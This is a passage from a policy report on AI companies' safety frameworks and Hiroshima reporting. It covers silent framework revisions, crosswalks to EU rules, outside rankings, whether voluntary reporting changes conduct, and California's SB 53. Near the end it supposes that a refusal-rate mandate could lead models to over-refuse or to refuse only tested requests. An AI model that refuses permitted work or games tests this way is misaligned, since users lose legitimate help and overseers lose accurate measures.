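Many Hiroshima answers refer to a company's safety framework, so checking whether the company has changed its promises means comparing versions of that document. Most people would rely on the company's own summary of changes instead. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much they would miss.

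Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, looked for every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and anything the developers had published about their revisions. For the seven developers with at least two labelled versions, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

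Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's account of the revision would know about each material change. A change was *announced* if the account identified it and its direction, even as part of a group. It was *partly announced* if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, and *silent* if the account did not mention it even in general terms. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and these contained 392 material changes:

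- 140 were announced
- 134 were partly announced
- 118 were silent

Readers would miss 118 ÷ 392 = 30 per cent of the changes if partly announced changes count as announced, and (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64 per cent if they count as silent. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so neither percentage includes its 88 material changes. Counting these as silent would raise the lower figure to 43 per cent.

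Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, became harder to check from one version to the next. The earlier version described a model that could speed up progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", so someone who read it without comparing the versions would probably assume the threshold had become easier to check.

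Companies also weakened existing commitments more often than they strengthened them. Leaving aside new commitments, 75 per cent of material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to about 48 per cent when the 173 new commitments are included. Meta's revision, for instance, added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for an old one, especially if only the old one contained a number.

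Weakened commitments were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of them were changed silently, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones, and the share was higher for weakened commitments in seven of the eight pairs. The people who write summaries of changes may simply be keener to describe what they have added, and Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened commitments.

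The format of the account made little measurable difference. Lists of changes left 61 per cent of changes silent and prose announcements 70 per cent, but with only eight pairs that gap could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, though what the items cover must matter too. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and OpenAI 12 for 42, or one item for every 3.5 changes in both cases. Yet 86 per cent of Microsoft's changes were silent on the strict reading, compared with 57 per cent of OpenAI's.

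A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, avoids the problem. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, and Zhu followed one of them in full. It marked all five material changes, including two that a reader of Anthropic's written summaries would have missed on the strict reading. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the version 3.0 policy of February 2026. Of that revision's 86 material changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Those 27 changes include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

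The study has some weaknesses. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict figure. They agreed much better on whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the lenient figure of 30 per cent is safer to quote. However, the lenient figure fell to 20 per cent when Zhu grouped commitments by section of the document. Even so, a reader who trusted the companies' summaries would have missed a substantial number of changes completely.

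Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced the text of a framework or related document without giving it a new version number, keeping the same web address or label. Two of the changes were material. This is a particular problem for Hiroshima reports that answer with links, because the linked text can change, whereas answers written in the report itself stay the same.

Under the EU code, signatories explain how and why they have changed their frameworks, and a Californian law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. But a company could meet either requirement with a general statement that it had made its safeguards "less prescriptive". Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Writing the list would take little effort, because the company already knows what it has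 edited, and readers could check it against the old and new versions. A redline would also satisfy the proposal, although readers would still have to work out which edits mattered.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

Companies that report under several schemes would like to write each answer once. A crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, shows them where they can reuse material. Readers can also use it to find the part of an EU document on the same subject as a Hiroshima answer.

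In June 2026, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, mapped version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework to the EU's AI Act and code. According to an article on the OECD's site, 80 per cent of the Hiroshima questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and 58 per cent of those questions, or about 46 per cent of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the EU rules. Another 34 per cent concern a subject that the EU rules cover but align less closely or not at all, and the remaining 20 per cent have no EU counterpart.

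Only 46 per cent of the questions align even partly, and that figure does not show how many align strongly. A company that has signed the EU code can still use much of the same evidence for its Hiroshima report. It would have to remove anything confidential first, because the AI Office receives documents that the OECD would publish in full.

Reuse works much less well in the other direction, from Hiroshima answers to the EU code. The 80 per cent is the share of Hiroshima questions that the code covers, so it does not measure how much of the code those questions cover. A form asking only whether a company tests its models would score 100 per cent on the same measure, because the code covers testing, but filling it in would not be enough to comply with the code.

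Two items on the same subject can also require very different things. For example, a company describes its incident procedures under the Hiroshima framework but reports individual incidents under the EU code. A company with an excellent written procedure could therefore give a full and truthful Hiroshima answer while breaking its commitments under the EU code by leaving incidents unreported. The OECD warns on its page of reports that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

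Partial matches are especially risky when people chain them together. A Hiroshima answer about a company's own tests partly matches the EU code's provisions on testing, which cover both internal tests and independent evaluators. Those provisions partly match the Canadian code's measure on third-party audits. But the first match concerns internal tests and the second concerns outside evaluators, so the Hiroshima answer may have nothing in common with the Canadian measure. Anyone who joined the two crosswalks without reading the texts would credit the company with a third-party audit when it had reported only its own tests.

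A crosswalk would be more reliable if each row listed what a company that satisfies one framework would still have to do to satisfy the other. For incidents, the row from the Hiroshima framework to the EU code could be worded "Report each serious incident to the AI Office by the deadline." The row in the other direction would be much shorter, perhaps "Describe your procedure in public."

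## Scores and rankings made by outsiders

Few customers or journalists will take the time to compare a dozen companies' reports closely, so several outside groups have condensed companies' documents into scores. Some scores measure what companies disclose, some what they promise, and some what they do. A company can do well on one kind of score and badly on another, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

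### How to build a score

Researchers choose criteria and decide how much weight to give each one. They then read a company's documents, grade them against each criterion, multiply the grades by the weights and add up the results. Every step involves judgement, but the weights are the easiest to overlook. Suppose researchers grade two imaginary companies out of 100:

| Criterion | Company A | Company B |
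|---|---|---|
| Testing | 80 | 40 |
| Security | 40 | 50 |
| Governance | 30 | 70 |

If testing counts for half the total and the other two criteria for a quarter each, Company A wins:

- A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 = 57.5
- B: 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 50

If governance counts for half instead, Company B wins:

- A: 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 45
- B: 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 57.5

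The ranking has reversed although neither company has changed anything. Both sets of weights are reasonable, since a customer worried about dangerous abilities might care most about testing and an investor most about governance. But someone who sees only the totals can't tell whose priorities they reflect.

### SaferAI's study of 12 safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, graded what 12 companies promised in the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. They scored each company on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The criteria come from earlier work that adapts practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI.

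Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible grades, from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework that does not mention a practice gets 0, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50. One researcher graded the first three areas and another graded governance, then two more checked all the grades for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for every grade, with quotations, so a company that disputes a grade can point to the passage it thinks they misread.

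| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
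| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark sets a high standard. The researchers call it aspirational and point out that the older industries had decades to develop their practices. The criteria also suit some companies better than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* observes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophes, which probably lowered their scores here.

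Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the weights. If governance counted for 15 per cent instead of 25, and the other three areas split the remaining weight equally, OpenAI would lead by 33 per cent to 32. The gap between these two companies and most of the others is much harder to reverse by changing the weights.

#### The peer ceiling

To find out how much companies could improve by copying one another, the researchers imagined a company that adopts the best practice found at any company on each criterion. They call its score the "peer ceiling". In the invented example above, this company would take its 80 for testing from Company A, and its 50 for security and 70 for governance from Company B. In the real study, the peer ceiling was 51 per cent, almost three times the median.

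The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit teams, but most AI companies have not written these practices into their frameworks. The gap is only 11 points in risk analysis, where the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

However, the ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It is 28 per cent, the same as OpenAI's score, but other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that area. Meta did better on risk tolerance, and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent to OpenAI's 10 for describing how secure a model must be at each level of danger. A company that combined these practices would score more than 28 per cent. The true overall ceiling is therefore probably above 51 per cent, and companies could learn more about risk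 analysis from one another than the study suggests.

For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best framework came from outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may be able to learn from smaller companies, though a company with less powerful models can also promise a lot without having to do much about it soon.

#### Vague wording, missing tolerances and few auditors

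The researchers gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. The weaker wording was especially common in promises to pause development. xAI's framework became vaguer between February and August 2025. In the earlier version, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the later one it wrote that it "may notify" them.

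Every company did badly on risk tolerance. xAI wrote of preventing misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI wrote of harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both companies described severity clearly, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. No company had a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, or described asking the public how much risk would be acceptable.

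Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because its framework is covered by the company's existing internal audit, though it is unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. More companies promised outside checks. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic to third-party reviews, limited to procedure, about once a year. But all 12 companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

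#### What the scores leave out

SaferAI graded only the written frameworks, so a company could score well without following its framework, or badly because a thin document left out its careful work. The researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and limits) despite promising to share its test results.

The researchers also checked whether a company had described a process, not whether the process was any good. A danger threshold can score well for clarity even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. Even with the checklists, reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 per cent or 50. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but that help could easily have made the framework fit SaferAI's criteria better than most.

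Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the researchers regraded them. Google DeepMind lost marks for, among other things, replacing the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which has since been replaced by version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation.

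The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that all five leading developers published fuller frameworks or updates as American and European compliance deadlines approached. SaferAI also maintains a public ranking, last updated in July 2026, which is the better source for anyone choosing between companies now.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score the conduct of the 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company does external red-teaming, and looked for answers in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

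A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it got no points. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a company has good reasons to keep its defences secret. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and no company scored more than two-thirds.) But for each security question, at least one company had published an answer, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

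Companies also received points for promises that did not apply to them. They averaged 92 per cent on watermarking and similar measures, but half made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark.

Two researchers graded every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. That is modest agreement, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of their disagreements to the wording of the commitments. For example, companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for partnering with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

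### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose, so a developer that discloses a bad practice can score as well as one that discloses a good one. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about the companies and their flagship models, covering training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much a model's good results come from having seen the test questions in training.

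The average had been 58 in 2024. The drop does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive in a year, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many of the questions and raised the standard for several of them. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

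Scores also depend on who gathers the evidence. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies wrote their own reports for the index and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Companies with more to disclose may have been more willing to write a report, but those that wrote one could also include facts that an outsider would have struggled to find.

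### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on a mix of promises, disclosure and conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers between 0 and 4.3 and averaged them. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

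The indicators range from safety test scores to military contracts. They include whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report, whether it has answered the institute's own survey, and whether it has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The last indicator measures a company's political position more than its safeguards.

The institute set no fixed weights and keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot recalculate the ranking with their own priorities. But experts who are free to use their judgement can notice things that a checklist would miss. For instance, they viewed Meta's written whistleblower policy fairly favourably but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that bars criticism of it. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official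 reports are truthful.

Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), emphasised that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Meta nevertheless rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes reflect both what the companies did and the indicators on military use and safety incidents that the institute had added since the previous edition.

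### Different scores for the same company

The table gives each company's score and its place in each ranking. The individual Transparency Index scores come from a list published by AIGazine.

| Company | Safety frameworks (SaferAI) | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st of 12) | 46 (4th of 13) | C+ (1st of 9) | 80% (2nd of 16) |
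| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 35 (7th) | C (2nd) | 83% (1st) |
| Google | 20% (5th) | 41 (5th) | C (3rd) | 77% (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (4th) | 31 (9th) | D+ (4th) | 67% (joint 5th) |
| Microsoft | 18% (joint 6th) | – | – | 73% (4th) |
| IBM | – | 95 (1st) | – | 53% (7th) |
| xAI | 16% (joint 8th) | 14 (joint last) | F (7th) | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in three of the four rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence because the rankings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. Two of the researchers behind the White House study also worked on the Transparency Index and modelled the study's method on it. All four groups also rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves.

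The percentages are not comparable across studies. Microsoft scored 73 per cent on its White House commitments and 18 per cent on its framework. But companies could earn a full point in the first study with fairly modest evidence, while SaferAI measured them against the nuclear industry.

Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what the researchers count. Meta is a point ahead in SaferAI's study because its framework has firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's has more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google is ahead in the other three, which draw on a wider range of evidence. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, another ranking, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI's result is the better one for comparing what the companies have promised, but not for comparing their research or test results.

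Even "transparency" means different things in different rankings. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, partly because the company publishes its models' standing instructions and a description of how they should behave. Anthropic did less well in the Transparency Index, scoring 46, but that index includes many questions about training data and computing power, which most large developers keep secret. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, answered nearly all of those questions. However, it scored zero for model-weight security in the White House study, one reason it ranked only seventh there.

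xAI has the most revealing difference. SaferAI gave it 75 per cent, the joint highest grade, for its promise to publish information about its risks. In the Transparency Index, which measures what companies have actually published, it came joint last. Neither score alone would have shown this gap between promise and practice.

### The Tokyo dispute over ranking

In June 2025, researchers presented a draft scoring system for Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo, and several participants strongly objected. According to *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a commentary on the OECD's website, they feared that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part, and make them focus on looking good instead of being open. The commentary largely agrees. It argues that companies deserve credit for choosing to be open, and that any evaluation should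 be qualitative and consider a company's circumstances.

The worry that scores would discourage participation is serious, because a company can avoid a bad score by not filing a report. If the weakest organisations left, the average report would look better, but the public would know less. A single ranking would also be unfair on almost any criteria, because it would compare Microsoft with a South Korean preparatory school.

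The worry about incentives is also reasonable. A company could raise its SaferAI score by changing "may" to "will" in its framework, even if its engineers did nothing differently. But the new wording might create a legal risk, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A cautious company might therefore keep "may" and accept a lower score, even if it intended to do what a competitor had promised.

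One argument for scoring is that it helps readers compare companies. A hospital that can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one will probably choose on price. If everyone who files a report gets the same credit, companies have little reason to write a good one. Comparison also shows what is feasible. Once G42 has committed to annual external audits, it is harder for a larger company to argue that they are impractical. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that an earlier ranking of technology companies on their respect for users' rights gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

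Evidence from the existing indexes is mixed on whether scoring encourages or discourages disclosure. When Wan and colleagues asked companies for reports for their index in 2024, 14 supplied them, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Being scored evidently did not stop them from taking part, and it may have encouraged them to reveal more. But in 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and received reports from only seven of the 13 they scored. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index answered its survey, but xAI, which had answered previously, did not. Low scores may have discouraged some companies, although the extra work or a change of staff could also explain the decline.

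The OECD cannot prevent rankings, because the Hiroshima reports are public and anyone can grade them. The Future of Life Institute already credits companies for taking part in the Hiroshima framework, which gives them a small incentive to file.

A better approach would be to publish a grade and a reason for each question, separately for developers and deployers, without adding up the grades. Readers could then choose their own weights. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did something similar in an early assessment of companies' policies against 42 practices. It published a spreadsheet in which readers could change the scores and see the totals change. With such a tool, a hospital could give privacy half the weight and ignore questions about weapons. Journalists could still turn the grades into a league table, but they would have to choose and defend the weights themselves.

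## Whether voluntary reporting changes what companies do

The G7 wanted the Hiroshima reports to make AI safer, but a company can file an excellent report without changing how it behaves. According to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who helped drive the Hiroshima process, said at an event in November 2025 that he hoped reporting would create a virtuous cycle, in which companies earn trust by reporting voluntarily and that trust brings them business.

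Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD explain in more detail how reporting is supposed to lead to safer AI. The case for it needs four premises:

1. Writing a report makes a company examine its own practices.
2. Readers can tell good practices from bad ones.
3. Readers reward companies for good practices.
4. The reward is worth more to a company than the cost of earning it.

Self-examination could improve a company's conduct even if nobody read the report. The other three premises must all be true, because customers cannot reward a careful supplier they cannot recognise, and companies will not change what they do for a reward smaller than the cost.

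### What companies learn by writing a report

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file reports. Seven were Japanese and four American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The interviews took 30 to 45 minutes per company, usually with the people who had written its report. Many of them valued the process of writing the report as well as the result. They had to bring departments together, which helped staff agree on how the company managed AI and who was responsible for what.

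Several companies gave examples at the November event. Naohiro Furukawa had handled AI governance alone at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, since 2020. He found some of the questions hard to answer, and working through them made him notice things he had overlooked. Rakuten's staff realised they could adapt many of their existing IT controls to AI. In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for companies preparing to report, SoftBank credits its participation with improving its ethics training and refining its rules on generative AI. These would be changes in conduct, though SoftBank does not say what it changed.

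KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, saved time by having ChatGPT draft answers from the company's published material. Its coordinator first replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name, and staff later checked and adjusted the drafts. Reusing published material is unlikely to reveal a weakness in a company's risk management, although the staff review might. Among the 11 companies interviewed, some mostly reorganised public information, while others had to collect new facts. Reuse is easiest for the large developers that have already published the most, so the companies with the most powerful models may learn the least from reporting.

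Writing a report probably prompts some self-examination, mainly at companies that have to go looking for the answers, but it is hard to know how much. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked on the reports and would like to think the effort was worthwhile, and nobody has compared their companies with similar ones that did not report. The handbook also assumes that companies already have a system for governing AI, so good governance at a company that reports may be the reason it was able to report, not a result of reporting.

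### Who reads the reports, and what they reward

Readers can seldom tell good practice from bad in the Hiroshima reports, because most answers are general and few include results. The handbook advises that "more than the details, what matters is the attitude toward disclosure", but a hospital choosing between suppliers needs the details.

Many people who might use the reports barely know about them. Around half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and relevant mailing lists and Slack channels, so the wider public presumably knows much less. Some companies in the Tokyo interviews said that even their own staff did not understand why the framework mattered.

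Ema and colleagues identified five audiences that companies had in mind. The table's first two columns summarise their findings, and the third is a judgement about whether a company would need good safeguards to get what it wants.

| Audience | What the company hopes to gain | Could a careless company gain it too? |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Visibility, and a reputation for following global norms | Yes, by taking part |
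| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules | Mostly, by taking part |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and responsibilities | Less easily, because they can ask further questions |
| The general public | Trust and a better brand | Probably, since few people can check |
| Its own employees | Agreement on how to govern AI | No, because staff have to do the work |

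One reason companies join is to influence future rules. NEC's representative said the company joined partly because it expected the framework to shape Japanese policy and wanted industry to have an early say. But NEC would have had that influence regardless of how strong its safeguards were.

There are a few signs that customers and investors notice voluntary reporting. NTT's representative reported more requests for advice from global companies and more enquiries from institutional investors. However, he linked these to the company's presentations and other publicity, so the content of its report may have had little to do with them. Preferred Networks, a smaller Japanese developer, says its participation has helped it earn clients' trust. But one person in the Tokyo interviews said the framework could become a strong driving force if shareholders and institutional investors came to value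 it, which suggests that they did not yet value it in spring 2025.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, is more enthusiastic. Its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, wrote a July 2026 article for the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She argues that companies struggle with differing national rules and need a common framework. That is a reasonable argument for a single reporting form, but it does not show that customers prefer companies with better safeguards. Salesforce also has an interest in the framework's success, because it helped to develop version 2.0 and would save money if more governments accepted a single report.

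The Brookings study by Bogen and colleagues also has industry ties, which it discloses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. These ties do not seem to have softened the study much, since its findings were often unflattering to the companies.

### Filing a report is cheaper than improving

A company will file a report if filing brings in more than it costs. But it will improve its safeguards only if the *extra* reward for better safeguards exceeds the cost of improving them. Suppose an imaginary company faces these figures:

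| | Cost per year | Extra business per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a report | €40,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Testing its models better | €500,000 | €30,000 | –€470,000 |

The company gains from filing but would lose money by testing better, so it files without improving its tests. Better testing brings in little business because most customers can't tell that it has improved. If they could, and this won the company another €600,000 of business, it would gain from both filing and testing better. High participation would be weak evidence that reporting improves conduct, since companies might be signing up for a reward that does not depend on how they behave.

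Filing a report also takes work. At Fujitsu, one employee had to reconcile the priorities of researchers, overseas offices and the departments for ethics, quality and security. Iida acknowledged that writing in English is a considerable burden for Japanese companies. Small firms may not have anyone to spare, and those that build on other companies' models may not know the answers.

### Pledges and reports

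The number of companies that file a report gives some idea of whether they think reporting is worthwhile. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it and encouraged them to report by 1 September. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a version 2.0 report on the OECD's register. Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Zalando were among those that did not. Some may still file, because the pledge set no firm deadline.

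Pledges were a poor predictor of which organisations would report. About ten of the 31 reports from June to September came from organisations not on the list of pledges, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. Four more reports appeared in November, all from organisations that were also not on the list.

The organisations that helped design the framework are an even better test, because they knew exactly what reporting involved. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 filed in the first round. OpenText has since filed, but Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta and Mistral AI still had not by the end of November 2026. Their reasons may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that they saw too little benefit in filing.

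Where companies took part, their governments often seem to have encouraged them. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, supplied nine of the first 24 reports. Its government publicised the participants and supported the handbook, and officials spoke at events for companies thinking of joining. French participation rose during France's G7 presidency. This suggests that companies respond more to their governments' attention than to demand from customers. Governments could use that influence to reward better practice, for instance by considering reports when they choose suppliers, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but officials would first need reports that let them tell good suppliers from bad ones.

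Some companies were not eligible to file. As of January 2026, the OECD's rules on who may report did not cover 13 of the countries that supported the Hiroshima process. One was the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, whose safety framework came third in SaferAI's study.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Some older industries have had voluntary codes long enough to show some results. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India, the chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required its members to follow codes on topics such as preventing pollution and accidents. In its early years the programme had no outside audits or real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

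In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They compared members with other chemical companies before and after the programme began, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must by law report their toxic releases. They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members; if anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industries struggle to regulate themselves effectively without explicit sanctions.

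Like the early Responsible Care programme, the Hiroshima framework lets companies vouch for themselves. They can use the OECD's brand without anyone checking their answers, so a company with poor safeguards can share the good name that more careful companies have earned. The chemical example also gives reason not to assume that volunteers are the most responsible companies, since a company with a bad reputation has more to gain from a good label.

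Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association, whereas each company decides separately whether to file a Hiroshima report. Hiroshima reports are also public, so an employee or competitor could contradict one. The most important difference is that AI companies' conduct is harder to measure. King and Lenox could measure what Responsible Care members did because the law already required factories to report their emissions. Nobody has a comparable record of how carefully AI companies test their models, so an AI programme could fail in the same way without researchers being able to show it.

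### What happened when climate reporting became compulsory

Climate reporting is a more encouraging example, though mostly for supporters of regulation. *Unmitigated?* describes how it developed. Companies began by reporting emissions and climate risks voluntarily, in inconsistent formats. Researchers collected the reports and identified what was missing. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common set of disclosures, and its recommendations later became part of mandatory standards.

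A 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which *Unmitigated?* cites, found that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the country required them to publish emissions in their annual reports. The comparison matters because emissions across Europe were changing for other reasons. If the peers' emissions fell by 5 per cent, for example, the British companies' emissions would have fallen by about 12.6 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.92).

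This is good evidence that disclosure can change conduct, but the disclosure was compulsory. Voluntary reporting had existed for years and had evidently left much undone. Its main contribution was to give regulators a shared vocabulary and a tested format.

The Hiroshima framework could do the same for AI, and its questions on agents and on who approves releases are good candidates for future rules. But AI safety has no unit like tonnes of emissions, which can be added up and which everyone agrees should fall. If the law required companies to publish the share of harmful requests their models refuse, for instance, they might train the models to refuse too much, or to refuse only the requests in the test. A compulsory AI report might therefore have less effect than the British emissions rule, or change companies' behaviour for the worse.

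### From voluntary frameworks to California law

AI reporting has started to move from voluntary to compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that major developers have made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concludes that reporting should be mandatory and standardised.

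The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Most of these subjects come from the voluntary codes, as the rough matches in this table show.

| Subject in SB 53 | Voluntary counterpart |
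|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Hiroshima action 10 |
| Thresholds for catastrophic risk | Seoul commitments |
| Measures to reduce those risks | Seoul commitments; Hiroshima action 1 |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Seoul commitments, in part |
| Assessment by third parties | White House commitments; Hiroshima action 1 |
| Updates to the framework | Annual updates to Hiroshima reports |
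| Security of unreleased model weights | White House commitments; Hiroshima action 6 |
| Serious incidents | Hiroshima actions 2 and 4 |
| Internal governance | Hiroshima action 5 |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Largely new |

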